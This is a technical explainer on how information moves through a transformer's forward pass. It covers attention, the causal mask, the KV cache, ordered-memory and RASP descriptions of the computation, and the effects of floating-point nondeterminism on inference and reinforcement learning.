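# Information Flow Constraints in Transformer Forward Passes

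## How a transformer reads a text and predicts the next token

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence by keeping one vector for each position and repeatedly mixing information between positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for machine translation, and it is now the standard architecture for large language models. The network's structure determines which later computations can use each intermediate result. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Mary Phuong and Marcus Hutter, 2022) describes that structure completely in about 50 lines of pseudocode, while real implementations take thousands of lines.

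A language model, in the technical sense that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give in *Speech and Language Processing*, is a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. After "Fido is a", a good model puts a lot of probability on "dog" and very little on "of". To write text with such a model, a program picks a word from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. (The 2017 transformer had two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Language models keep roughly the decoder half.)

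"Fido is a dog" will serve as the example throughout. It comes from the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*.

### Tokens, positions and vectors

Before the network processes a text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Most common English words are single tokens, but words in other languages tend to be split into more pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. A real tokenizer might well split "Fido" in two, but nothing below depends on that, so this example treats each of the four words as one token.

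A token's position is its place in the text, counting from 0. In "Fido is a dog", "Fido" is at position 0, "is" at 1, "a" at 2 and "dog" at 3.

The model holds a table with one vector, called an embedding, for each entry in the vocabulary. A vector is a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width: 512 in the original transformer and 12,288 in GPT-3. Looking up "a" in the table gives the same vector wherever "a" appears in the text, so the model needs another way to represent word order. The simplest method is to add a second vector that depends only on the position. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They also tried learned position vectors and got nearly identical results. Many later models instead include the distance between two tokens in the attention calculation.

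h(i, l) denotes the vector at position i after layer l. For the token "a" at position 2, h(2, 0) is the starting vector, before any layer has run, and h(2, 1) is the vector after the first layer. If the model has L layers, it predicts the token at position 3 from the final vector, h(2, L).

Without any layers, the model would have to predict the next token from h(2, 0), which holds only "a" and the fact that it is the third token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a model can at best reproduce the statistics of word pairs. That is enough to predict "Obama" after "Barack", but it doesn't help here, because almost anything can follow "a". The model can favor "dog" only if the vector at position 2 contains information from position 0.

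### Layers and the residual stream

A layer is one attention step followed by one feed-forward step, and a model applies its layers in a fixed order. The attention step brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward step then processes the vector at each position separately. Both steps add their output to the vector already there:

m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention output for position i

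h(i, l) = m(i, l) + feed-forward output for m(i, l)

Here m(i, l) is the halfway result. Each layer adds to the old vector without overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues call this running total the residual stream, and define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, the final vector at position 2 is the starting vector for "a" plus 192 additions, two from each layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* that the total mostly represents the token at that position in the first layers and usually represents the next token near the top.

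The feed-forward step is a small two-layer network:

FFN(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ lengthens the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the original transformer), the maximum replaces every negative number with zero, and W₂ brings the result back to the model's width. W₁, W₂ and the two offsets b₁ and b₂ are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer. In *Transformers for software engineers*, Nelson Elhage (2022) prefers to describe this step one neuron at a time. Each neuron computes one number from the vector, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, multiplies its own fixed vector by the result, and adds the product to the stream. Each neuron's computation is nearly trivial, but GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each layer.

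Real models also rescale the vector before each step, by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation, to keep training stable. The formulas here omit this because rescaling acts on each position separately, so it moves no information between positions.

### Attention

Attention is the one operation in the network that carries information from position to position. It starts by computing three shorter vectors from each position's current vector, by multiplying it with three matrices that the model has learned:

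- the query q(i), which stands for what position i needs
- the key k(i), which other positions' queries are matched against
- the value v(i), which holds what position i passes on

The essay *an analogy for understanding transformers* compares a transformer to a line of people, one per word. Each person asks everyone behind them a question, the people who have the relevant information reply, and everyone uses the replies to ask better questions in the next round. The query is the question, the match between query and key determines who replies, and the value is the reply. The analogy is loose because everyone actually replies, but some replies count much more than others.

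How loudly is a matter of arithmetic. The score of position j for position i is the dot product of query and key (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up), divided by the square root of their length d:

s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1:

α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, 0)) + exp(s(i, 1)) + … + exp(s(i, i))]

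The result for position i is the average of the values under these weights:

o(i) = α(i, 0) · v(0) + α(i, 1) · v(1) + … + α(i, i) · v(i)

In this example with made-up numbers, position 2 is the "a" in "Fido is a", and its query is q(2) = (1, 1, 0, 2). Queries and keys have four entries, and values have two. Since d = 4, attention divides every dot product by √d = 2.

| Position | Token | Key | Dot product with q(2) | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value |
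|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fido | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (4, 0) |
| 1 | is | (0, 0, 3, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | a | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (1, 0) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the weights. The weighted average of the values is 0.665 · (4, 0) + 0.090 · (0, 1) + 0.245 · (1, 0), or about (2.91, 0.09). Two thirds of the weight falls on "Fido", so the result is mostly Fido's value. Another matrix maps this average back to the model's width, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream at position 2, so the vector for "a" now contains some information about Fido.

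Dividing by √d is meant to keep the scores from growing with d, the number of entries in the query and key vectors. If those entries behave like independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of the two vectors has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where it barely responds to small changes, which would make training difficult.

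A layer does all this several times in parallel. Each copy, called a head, has its own matrices, so it can pick out something different. The original transformer had 8 heads per layer, each working with vectors of 64 numbers, while GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer and vectors of 128 numbers. Vaswani and colleagues describe the layer as joining the heads' results end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as each head independently adding its own contribution to the residual stream.

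### The causal mask

The sums in the formulas above stop at position i. This restriction, called the causal mask, means that position i draws only on itself and earlier positions.

The mask is needed in training, when the whole sentence is already present and the model must predict "dog" at position 2. Suppose the key for "dog", at position 3, is (1, 1, 0, 2). Its dot product with q(2) is 6, its score is 3, and exp(3) is 20.09. Without a mask, "dog" would get 64% of the weight, and the model could learn to copy the answer, which is useless for writing new text. So the software sets every score for a later position to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so "dog" gets no weight and the weights in the table don't change.

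Because every layer has the mask, h(i, l) depends only on the tokens at positions 0 to i. For example, the vectors for "Fido" are the same whether the text continues with "is a dog" or "was late for dinner".

### The prediction, and what counts as one forward pass

After the last layer, the model multiplies h(2, L) by a final matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into the output distribution, which gives the probability that each token comes next. Some programs always take the most probable token, and others draw at random according to the probabilities. The same matrix and softmax work at every position, so h(0, L) yields a prediction of what follows "Fido", and h(1, L) yields a prediction of what follows "Fido is".

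In this report, a forward pass means the computation from the tokens so far to the prediction of the next one, with no newly generated token fed back. Other papers use the term more loosely. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) uses it in contrast to the backward pass, the part of training that works back from the error to the parameters. In *InfoFlow KV* (2026), a single forward pass processes an entire input context. *PrefillShare* (2026) uses the term for a function that takes either a whole prompt or a single new token whose predecessors are already in memory. Under this report's definition, predicting "dog" from "Fido is a" is one forward pass, which includes the computation at positions 0, 1 and 2 even if the machine did it earlier and saved the results.

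### Training on a whole text, writing one token at a time

The same network runs in two quite different settings.

During training, the whole text is available, so the correct next token at each position is known. "Fido is a dog" gives three predictions to check: "is" after "Fido", "a" after "Fido is", and "dog" after "Fido is a". The error at each position, called the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If "dog" got a probability of 0.5, the loss there is 0.69, and if it got only 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Training averages the loss over the positions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and then repeats the process with more text.

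The network can process all the positions in parallel. Every vector after layer 1 depends only on vectors from before layer 1, so the hardware computes h(0, 1), h(1, 1), h(2, 1) and h(3, 1) at once, then does the same for layer 2, and so on. During training, developers fill the model's whole window with text, joining short documents together where necessary. Meta trained its open-weight model Llama 3 with windows of 8,192 tokens, so a single run through the layers gave thousands of predictions to learn from.

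When the model generates text, the later tokens do not exist yet. If a user supplies the prompt "Fido is a", all three tokens are known, so the model can process them together, much as in training. Engineers call this phase prefill. The program picks "dog" from the distribution at position 2. The token "dog" then goes in at position 3 and passes through all the layers alone to predict position 4. This second phase, with one token per step, is called decoding.

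At each layer, attention for the new token uses the keys and values of positions 0, 1 and 2. The mask guarantees that these have not changed, so the program stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. The cache holds the keys and values of every layer and position, and each new token adds one entry per layer. Old queries are not stored because each query is used only at its own position. The vectors are the same as in training because of the order in which each layer writes and reads its keys and values.

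The cache is large. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, give its size in bytes as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for keys plus values. Their example resembles Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (several queries share each one, to save space), 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. That comes to 320 KiB per token, or 1.25 MiB for "Fido is a dog". A text of 128K tokens needs about 40 GiB. And every decoding step has to read the whole cache again: by Li and colleagues' estimate, writing 32K tokens after a prompt of that length means moving roughly 1.5 million gigabytes out of memory. That's why decoding tends to be limited by the speed of the memory, whereas prefill is usually limited by the speed of the arithmetic.

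### How a recurrent network differs

Before 2017 the leading models for text were recurrent networks. A recurrent network carries a single state along the text and updates it at each token:

state(i) = f(state(i−1), token i)

In the example, state(0) comes from "Fido", state(1) from state(0) and "is", and state(2) from state(1) and "a". This is attractive because the state stays the same size however long the text gets, so there is no growing cache, and each new token takes the same amount of computation.

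Recurrent networks are slow to train because their states must be computed in order. All the tokens are known in advance, and the network can look up their embeddings together, but state(2) can't begin until state(1) is complete. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) adds that the backward pass, which traces the error through the states in reverse, is also sequential. A text of 4,096 tokens therefore requires 4,096 updates, one after another, on hardware that is fast only when it does many computations at once. A transformer with 96 layers needs 96 sequential steps, however long the text is. Nostalgebraist describes training a recurrent network as a nested loop over layers and positions, and training a transformer as a single loop over layers. However, a transformer's attention compares every position with every earlier one, so the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's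 length.

Transformers became dominant in large part because they were fast to train. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics processors, and it beat the best earlier English-to-German translation systems with a fraction of the training computation.

Mamba and similar models avoid this problem by restricting the update to one that is linear in the state. These updates can be combined in groups, so a text of n tokens takes about log₂ n rounds instead of n steps. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) says that general nonlinear updates still usually require token-by-token processing. Danieli and colleagues avoided this for some networks by treating all the states as unknowns in one large system of equations. They guess every state at once and correct the guesses in parallel with Newton's method, which solves equations by repeated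 approximation. Three rounds of correction were enough, and they trained recurrent models with 7 billion parameters that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size. They first had to simplify the update function to limit the computation needed for the corrections, and any new update function must be checked separately to confirm that a few rounds are enough.

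## The forward pass as a program with ordered memory blocks

Like a recurrent network, a transformer passes results from earlier positions to later ones, but under restrictions that keep any position from having to wait for the one before it to finish. In *information flow in transformers*, nostalgebraist describes these restrictions as rules about which parts of a program's memory each line of code can use. Their purpose is to let training process all positions at once, though a programmer might mistake them for good coding practice, like a ban on global variables.

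### A function with memory

Treat the model as one long function f, which takes a token x and its position i and returns the next token. (Really it returns a probability distribution, but a single token keeps the notation short.) If f works perfectly on the example, then:

- f("Fido", 0) = "is"
- f("is", 1) = "a"
- f("a", 2) = "dog"

f has a state that persists between calls, so the call for "a" can use information stored during the call for "Fido". Without that state, f would be a pure function, whose output depends only on its arguments, and it couldn't get "dog" from "a" and 2.

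The state consists of memory blocks in a fixed order: memory_0, memory_1 and so on. A small model has around ten of them and a very large one has 100 or more. Each block has one cell for each position, so "Fido" has a cell in memory_0, another in memory_1, and so on. The function can use the blocks only through a single instruction that writes and then reads, and it must follow these access rules:

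- The write goes into the cell for the current position, i.
- The read covers cells 0 to i of the same block, including the cell just written.
- The function executes the instruction exactly once for each block, in order.

Slightly adapted, nostalgebraist's pseudo-code looks like this:

```
f(x, i) {
    calculate a0 from x and i;
    write a0 to memory_0 at position i;
    z0 = read memory_0 at positions 0…i;

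    calculate a1 from x, i and z0;
    write a1 to memory_1 at position i;
    z1 = read memory_1 at positions 0…i;

    [the same for every further block]

    return the next token;
}
```

Each part of the program corresponds to a part of the transformer:

| Program | Transformer |
|---|---|
| memory_0, memory_1, … | keys and values of layer 1, layer 2, … |
| one cell | keys and values of one position in that layer, for all heads |
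| write | multiply the current vector by the key and value matrices and store the results |
| read | compare the query with the keys and average the values |
| calculation between two instructions | feed-forward step |
| local variables x, i, z0, z1, … | residual stream |
| all blocks during text generation | KV cache |

Layer l+1 computes the cells of memory_l from the vectors h(j, l), and then reads them. The indices differ by one because blocks are numbered from 0 and layers from 1. GPT-3's 96 layers therefore use memory_0 to memory_95.

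### What each cell can reflect

Layer l+1 at position i has two inputs: its own vector h(i, l), and cells 0 to i of memory_l. The model computes cell j of that block from h(j, l) alone. This gives the dependency rule:

h(i, l+1) can depend on h(j, l) only for j ≤ i

*Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) states the same rule as a consequence of the causal mask. Applied repeatedly, the rule means that a result from layer k at one position can affect a later position only in layer k+1 or above.

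For a model with four layers, this table shows what each cell can reflect, including how far the model had processed the earlier words when the current position last read them:

| Block | Position 0, "Fido" | Position 1, "is" | Position 2, "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| memory_0 | "Fido" alone | "is" alone | "a" alone |
| memory_1 | "Fido" after layer 1 | "Fido is", with "Fido" unprocessed | "Fido is a", with earlier words unprocessed |
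| memory_2 | "Fido" after layer 2 | "Fido is", with position 0 as of layer 1 | "Fido is a", with positions 0 and 1 as of layer 1 |
| memory_3 | "Fido" after layer 3 | "Fido is", with position 0 as of layer 2 | "Fido is a", with positions 0 and 1 as of layer 2 |
| none (prediction) | "Fido" after layer 4 | "Fido is", with position 0 as of layer 3 | "Fido is a", with positions 0 and 1 as of layer 3 |

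The program does not write the final layer's output (last row) to any block, so that output can influence later positions only through the token the program picks.

Suppose the model needs two layers to work out that Fido is probably a dog. That result is in h(0, 2), so it enters memory_2. Position 2 can then read it in layer 3, which leaves layer 4 for further computation. If the model needed all four layers, the result would never enter a block, and position 2 could not read it.

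The rules thus impose a tradeoff. In a model with L layers, the data in memory_k has been processed by k layers, and a position reading it has L−k layers left, counting the layer that does the reading. In GPT-3, a read from memory_19 returns the output of 19 layers and leaves 77, while a read from memory_77 returns the output of 77 layers and leaves 19. Other things being equal, the later block is better to read because it can hold results that take more than 19 layers to compute, but the program has fewer layers left in which to use them.

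### Two ways to run the same program

When the model writes text, the program runs f("Fido", 0) from beginning to end, which fills cell 0 of every block. Then it runs f("is", 1), which fills cell 1 of every block, and so on.

When the whole text is available, as in training, three copies of f can run side by side:

1. All three copies calculate up to the first instruction. None needs anything from the others yet.
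2. All three write, which fills cells 0, 1 and 2 of memory_0.
3. All three read, each from the cells up to its own position.
4. All three calculate up to the next instruction, and the process repeats with memory_1.

The next table lists when each run computes each vector, counting one layer as one step. The first number is the step in the sequential run, and the second is the step in the parallel run.

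| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 1 | 9 / 1 |
| Layer 2 | 2 / 2 | 6 / 2 | 10 / 2 |
| Layer 3 | 3 / 3 | 7 / 3 | 11 / 3 |
| Layer 4 | 4 / 4 | 8 / 4 | 12 / 4 |

Layer 3 at position 1 needs the results of layer 2 at positions 0 and 1. The sequential run computes these in steps 2 and 6 and uses them in step 7, while the parallel run computes both in step 2 and uses them in step 3. By the dependency rule, the inputs to any entry are one row up, in the same column or further left, so both runs compute them before they compute the entry. Both runs start from the same embeddings and apply the same formulas, so their first rows match. Each later row depends only on the row above it, so those rows match too. The program never overwrites a cell, so it reads the same value no matter how long ago the cell was written.

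The two runs have different data in memory at any given moment. When the sequential run starts on "is", memory_3 already has a cell for "Fido", while in the parallel run memory_3 is still empty. When the parallel run reads memory_0 for "is", that block already has a cell for "a", which doesn't exist yet in the sequential run. The rule about order stops f from reading the deeper blocks, and the rule about positions stops it from reading the later cells, so everything f can read is available in both runs.

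This argument doesn't require each block to be read exactly once. It would still hold if layer 3 read memory_0 again, because both runs have filled the necessary cells by then.

Reading ahead is another matter. Suppose the first line of f could read memory_3 at earlier positions. This would cost nothing during text generation, where that data is just sitting there. In training, though, layer 1 at position 1 would have to wait for layer 3 at position 0, and layer 1 at position 2 would have to wait for layer 3 at position 1. The longest chain of steps, in which each needs the result of the one before, is called the serial depth. Here it would grow from 4 to 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. For n positions and L layers, it would be

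(n−1)(L−1) + L

If every layer reads the top layer's keys and values for earlier tokens, processing 4,096 tokens through 96 layers takes 389,121 sequential steps instead of 96. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Layer KV Sharing for Efficient LLM Inference* (Wu, Wu and Tu, 2024) tested designs in which every layer reads keys and values from an upper layer. These did better than the alternatives when the cache had to be very small, but they needed more training and processed prompts more slowly.

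The strongest argument for nostalgebraist's description is that a set of rules that look arbitrary follows almost entirely from one requirement. The model gets the benefits of recurrence because each position can build on what earlier positions wrote and leave results for later ones. If all the copies of f run at the same pace, the data one copy needs from another is always there by the time it reads, so no copy has to wait.

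This recurrence is limited, however. A recurrent network updates its state at every token, but in a transformer with 96 layers, information can move between positions at most 96 times before it reaches a prediction, no matter how long the text is.

### Counting the routes

Within that limit, information can take many routes. Suppose it starts in cell 0 of memory_0 and has to reach position 2 through a read from memory_1. It must move two positions to the right and one block up, and it can do so in three ways:

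1. Position 0 reads its own cell in memory_0 and writes the result to memory_1, where position 2 reads it.
2. Position 1 reads cell 0 of memory_0 and writes the result to memory_1, where position 2 reads it.
3. Position 2 reads cell 0 of memory_0, writes the result to its own cell in memory_1, and reads it back.

In general, a route across m positions and n blocks is a sequence of m moves to the right and n moves up, in any order. The number of such sequences is

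C(m+n, n) = (m+n)! / (m! · n!)

This gives 3 for m = 2 and n = 1, and about 138 billion for m = 20 and n = 20. The formula doesn't count the variants in which information stays in the residual stream and skips an attention or feed-forward step, so the real number is larger.

All 138 billion routes have the same serial depth because each goes up exactly 20 blocks. Moving to the right adds no steps, since a single read can reach back across any distance. A route that stops at ten intermediate positions therefore passes through as many layers as one that makes a single jump. Having more routes gives the model more ways to combine and transform the same information. Counting them doesn't establish whether trained models use their earlier internal states, which takes experiments to determine.

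Barbero and colleagues use these routes to bound how strongly the final vector can respond to each input token. The bound sums all the routes from that token to the prediction, each weighted by the attention along it. In the four-layer example, "a" has 1 route to the prediction at position 2, "is" has 4 and "Fido" has 10. The researchers see this as one reason why Google's Gemini 1.5 was better at copying the start of a sequence than the end. When they gave it a long string of ones followed by a zero and asked for the last digit, it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. It did considerably better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit. But the bound is only an upper limit, and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed. A model can still preserve its last token by attending to it in every layer.

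The number of routes is also a poor measure of how much information gets through. At each position the attention weights sum to 1, so the routes share a fixed total weight. If every position spreads its attention evenly over the cells it can see, and nothing else acts on the vectors, then after four layers the vector at position 2 is 89% "Fido", 10% "is" and 1% "a". *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that with more layers, a model consisting only of such causal attention converges exponentially on the first token. Real models also have a residual stream, which carries each position's own vector forward. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes it and finds that this convergence is no longer inevitable. At realistic depths the theory often produces a U-shaped profile, in which the start and end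 of the text have more influence than the middle.

### Where the description simplifies

The line "z0 = read memory_0" gives f weighted averages of the cells, not a copy of every cell. In GPT-3, the heads of a layer return 12,288 numbers in total, whether the block has 3 cells or 2,000. Averaging can hide differences between texts. Barbero and colleagues prove that repeating the last token of a long enough text makes almost no difference to the final vector, provided that the effect of the position information fades with distance. When they asked Gemma 7B, an open-weight model from Google, to count ones, adding another 1 to a sequence of around 50 digits changed the final vector by little more than rounding error. In a copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the final vectors distinct.

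The pseudo-code also lets f keep x, i, z0, z1 and everything else it has read in separate local variables, whereas in the transformer all of it must fit in the residual stream, a vector of fixed width. *Transformers for software engineers* describes this vector as an opaque data structure with two operations: a component can take its dot product with another vector, or add something to it. Nelson Elhage suspects that models store far more features than the vector has entries, which introduces some noise. This is possible because a high-dimensional space contains a huge number of directions that are almost perpendicular to each other. Even so, a value that f read in layer 1 is available in layer 50 only if the residual stream still holds it in a usable form.

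Many models also break the rule of one block per layer. In *Reducing Transformer Key-Value Cache Size with Cross-Layer Attention*, Brandon, Mishra and colleagues (2024) let pairs of neighboring layers share one block. The second layer of each pair computes new queries but reads the keys and values that the first layer wrote. Training stays parallel because the second layer reads only from an earlier layer.

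They trained models with about a billion parameters and 20 layers, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (lower is better). Halving the number of blocks from 20 to 10 raised perplexity only from 13.54 to 13.60, while shrinking the keys and values to get the same saving raised it to 13.81. Two variants that each stored 11 blocks also bear on the tradeoff between early and late blocks. In one, a long run of layers reread the second layer's block, and perplexity was 14.03. In the other, a similar run reread the tenth layer's block, and perplexity was 13.75. That is what we would expect if later blocks hold more useful data, but they trained only one model of each kind.

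Released models have since begun to share memory across layers. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) survey 59 model releases in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* and describe this as an emerging trend. Some models in Google's Gemma 4 family do it in their later layers. Such a layer reuses the keys and values of the most recent earlier layer of the same type that still computes its own (Raschka, *kv sharing*).

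"The same type" matters because Gemma 4 has two types of layers. According to *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026), the 31B model has 10 global layers, which read all the earlier cells, and 50 sliding-window layers, which read only the most recent 1,024. In the pseudo-code, a sliding window changes the start of the read from 0 to i−1023. The dependency rule still holds, but information has fewer routes from earlier cells to later ones.

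Information from further back can still arrive in stages, moving up to one window per layer, so 50 such layers could in principle carry it across about 51,000 positions. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that the useful range stays close to a single window regardless of depth, because averaging dilutes the information at each stage and the residual stream favors each position's own content. Gemma 4 may keep some global layers because these multi-layer routes can carry almost no information.

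### Rounding and the mismatch between training and use

The sequential and parallel runs give identical results in exact arithmetic, but computers round, so two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get different results. For example, with ordinary floating-point numbers, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Fast software often changes the order of additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) gives an example with 80 cells in the cache and 48 new tokens. A program that adds in chunks of 32 needs four chunks if it handles all 128 cells together. If it handles the cached and new cells separately, it needs five, three for the cached cells and two for the new ones, which changes the sums. The order can also depend on how many other users' requests the server is processing at the same time.

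These tiny differences can flip a close decision between two tokens, and after that the texts diverge. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen3 model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fixed order raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

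*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared generation with a KV cache to recomputing everything at each token, using three open-weight models on 600 math problems each. With 16-bit numbers, the two methods disagreed on about 1% of tokens. With 32-bit numbers, they never disagreed, which suggests that rounding is the cause. The paper's headline result is that the texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs. This is hard to reconcile with the 1% rate, at which roughly a quarter of 128-token texts should be the same under both methods.

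A mismatch of this size hardly matters to someone chatting with a model, but it can ruin reinforcement learning. There, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Developers typically generate the answers with fast serving software and compute the updates with different software. Both load the same parameters but assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens, so the updates are based on a different model from the one that wrote the answers.

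*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the mismatch by comparing standard serving software with a version that matches the training software bit for bit. In one experiment with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the two runs differed only in this mismatch. The standard run improved at first but got worse after step 280, and its score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact match, the score kept rising and reached 0.534.

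The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where each layer sends a token to only a few of many alternative feed-forward networks. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that the differences stayed close to rounding error in an ordinary model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny difference could make the two programs send a token to different networks, which occasionally led to very large disagreements. They compensate for the mismatch, without removing it, by reweighting each token in the update by the ratio of its two probabilities, with a cap on large ratios.

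Developers can also eliminate the mismatch. In 2025, vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reported bitwise identical results from training and serving a small Qwen3 model, although training took 2.4 times as long. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* achieves the same for a model spread over several graphics processors by fixing the order of addition within and across them.

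## The forward pass as operations on whole sequences

The ordered-memory description follows one position at a time through the function f. The same computation can also be described in terms of the parallel run, where each step takes a whole sequence, with one value per position, and turns it into another sequence of the same length. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, made this into a small programming language called RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. Recurrent networks already had a theoretical counterpart in finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols, but transformers had none.

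RASP rests on the view that a transformer's behavior follows from which programs are short in the language. For example, a finite automaton needs only two states to tell whether a string has an even or odd number of ones, but this is awkward for a transformer, which can't update a state once per token. No finite automaton can sort a list, but a four-line RASP program can sort distinct numbers. It counts how many numbers are smaller than each one to find that number's place in the sorted list, then moves the number there.

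### The operations

A RASP program starts from two sequences, tokens and indices. For the word "dog", with each letter as a token, these are [d, o, g] and [0, 1, 2]. The program builds new sequences with these operations:

- An element-wise operation computes each entry from entries at the same position. For example, indices + 1 is [1, 2, 3].
- select(keys, queries, condition) compares every query with every key and returns a table of true and false values, the selection matrix. Row i marks the positions that position i will read.
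- aggregate(matrix, values) averages the values that each row marks. If a row marks only one position, the result is simply the value there, so the operation can also move letters around.

| RASP | Transformer |
|---|---|
| tokens and indices | starting vectors |
| element-wise operation | feed-forward step |
| select | attention weights of one head |
| aggregate | weighted average of the values |
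| all sequences computed so far | residual stream |

RASP has no loops that depend on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Selection is pairwise, so whether position 2 reads position 0 can't depend on what is at position 1 unless an earlier step has already brought that information into position 0 or 2. Unlike softmax attention, a selection matrix gives equal weight to every position it marks. The original version of RASP describes an encoder, which has no causal mask, so every position can read every other.

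### Reversing a word by hand

This program, slightly adapted from Weiss and colleagues, reverses any word:

```
length  = 1 / aggregate(select_all, indices == 0)
target  = length - indices - 1
flip    = select(indices, target, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first line has to work out the length, since no position knows it at the start. Counting true as 1, the sequence "indices == 0" is [1, 0, 0]. Its average over the whole word is 1/3, and the reciprocal is 3. The second line gives [3, 3, 3] − [0, 1, 2] − 1 = [2, 1, 0], the position that each position should read. The last two lines produce the selection matrix and the result:

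| Position | Target | Reads "d" (0) | Reads "o" (1) | Reads "g" (2) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | no | no | yes | g |
| 1 | 1 | no | yes | no | o |
| 2 | 0 | yes | no | no | d |

The program uses attention twice, and the second use depends on the first. A layer's queries come from the previous layer's output, so the two uses can't share a layer. Layer 1 must find the length with its attention step and the target with its feed-forward step before the attention step in layer 2 can look up the right letter.

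With a causal mask the program fails, because position 0 can't read the "g" at position 2. The first line would also change, because position i would average over i + 1 entries and "length" would be the number of tokens so far. A language model can still reverse a word, but it has to write the reversed version after the original.

### From a program to a number of layers and heads

The same reasoning works for any RASP program. Each aggregate becomes an attention head in a layer after everything it depends on, and each element-wise operation goes into the earliest layer where its inputs are available. This gives an upper bound on the transformer size needed, though a cleverer program might need a smaller one.

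Even counting takes some care, because a head returns averages, not totals. If the text begins with a special marker, a head can select the marker along with the k positions being counted. The marker then gets a weight of 1/(k + 1), from which the feed-forward step can recover k. Without a marker, the program needs a second head.

Press and colleagues (2020) rearranged the steps inside transformers and found that moving feed-forward steps toward the bottom made the models worse, while moving attention steps there made them better. The order of operations also explains this result. Before the first aggregate, each position has only its own token and index, so a long series of element-wise operations has no other information to process.

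To test the bounds, Weiss and colleagues trained four transformers of the predicted size on each task, and then trained smaller ones. "Double histogram" asks how many distinct tokens occur as often as the current one. "Most frequent" lists the distinct tokens by frequency. The Dyck tasks ask whether brackets of one or two types balance up to each position. (The Dyck-2 program needs one operation that RASP lacks.)

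| Task | Layers, heads | Best accuracy | Average accuracy | One layer fewer | One layer fewer, twice the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.58% | 99.0% | 40.5% | 83.5% |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96% | 99.8% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Most frequent | 3, 2 | 95.99% | 93.9% | 84.0% | 90.2% |
| Dyck-1 | 2, 1 | 99.67% | 99.3% | 96.9% | 96.4% |
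| Dyck-2 | 3, 1 | 99.85% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 94.1% |

The predicted sizes were nearly always enough. For reversal, the second layer is clearly necessary, and extra heads don't make up for its absence. Sorting is the exception. The one-layer models spread their attention almost evenly, apparently counting how often each token occurs and working out the sorted list from the counts. This works only because the alphabet is small, and it isn't the program Weiss and colleagues wrote.

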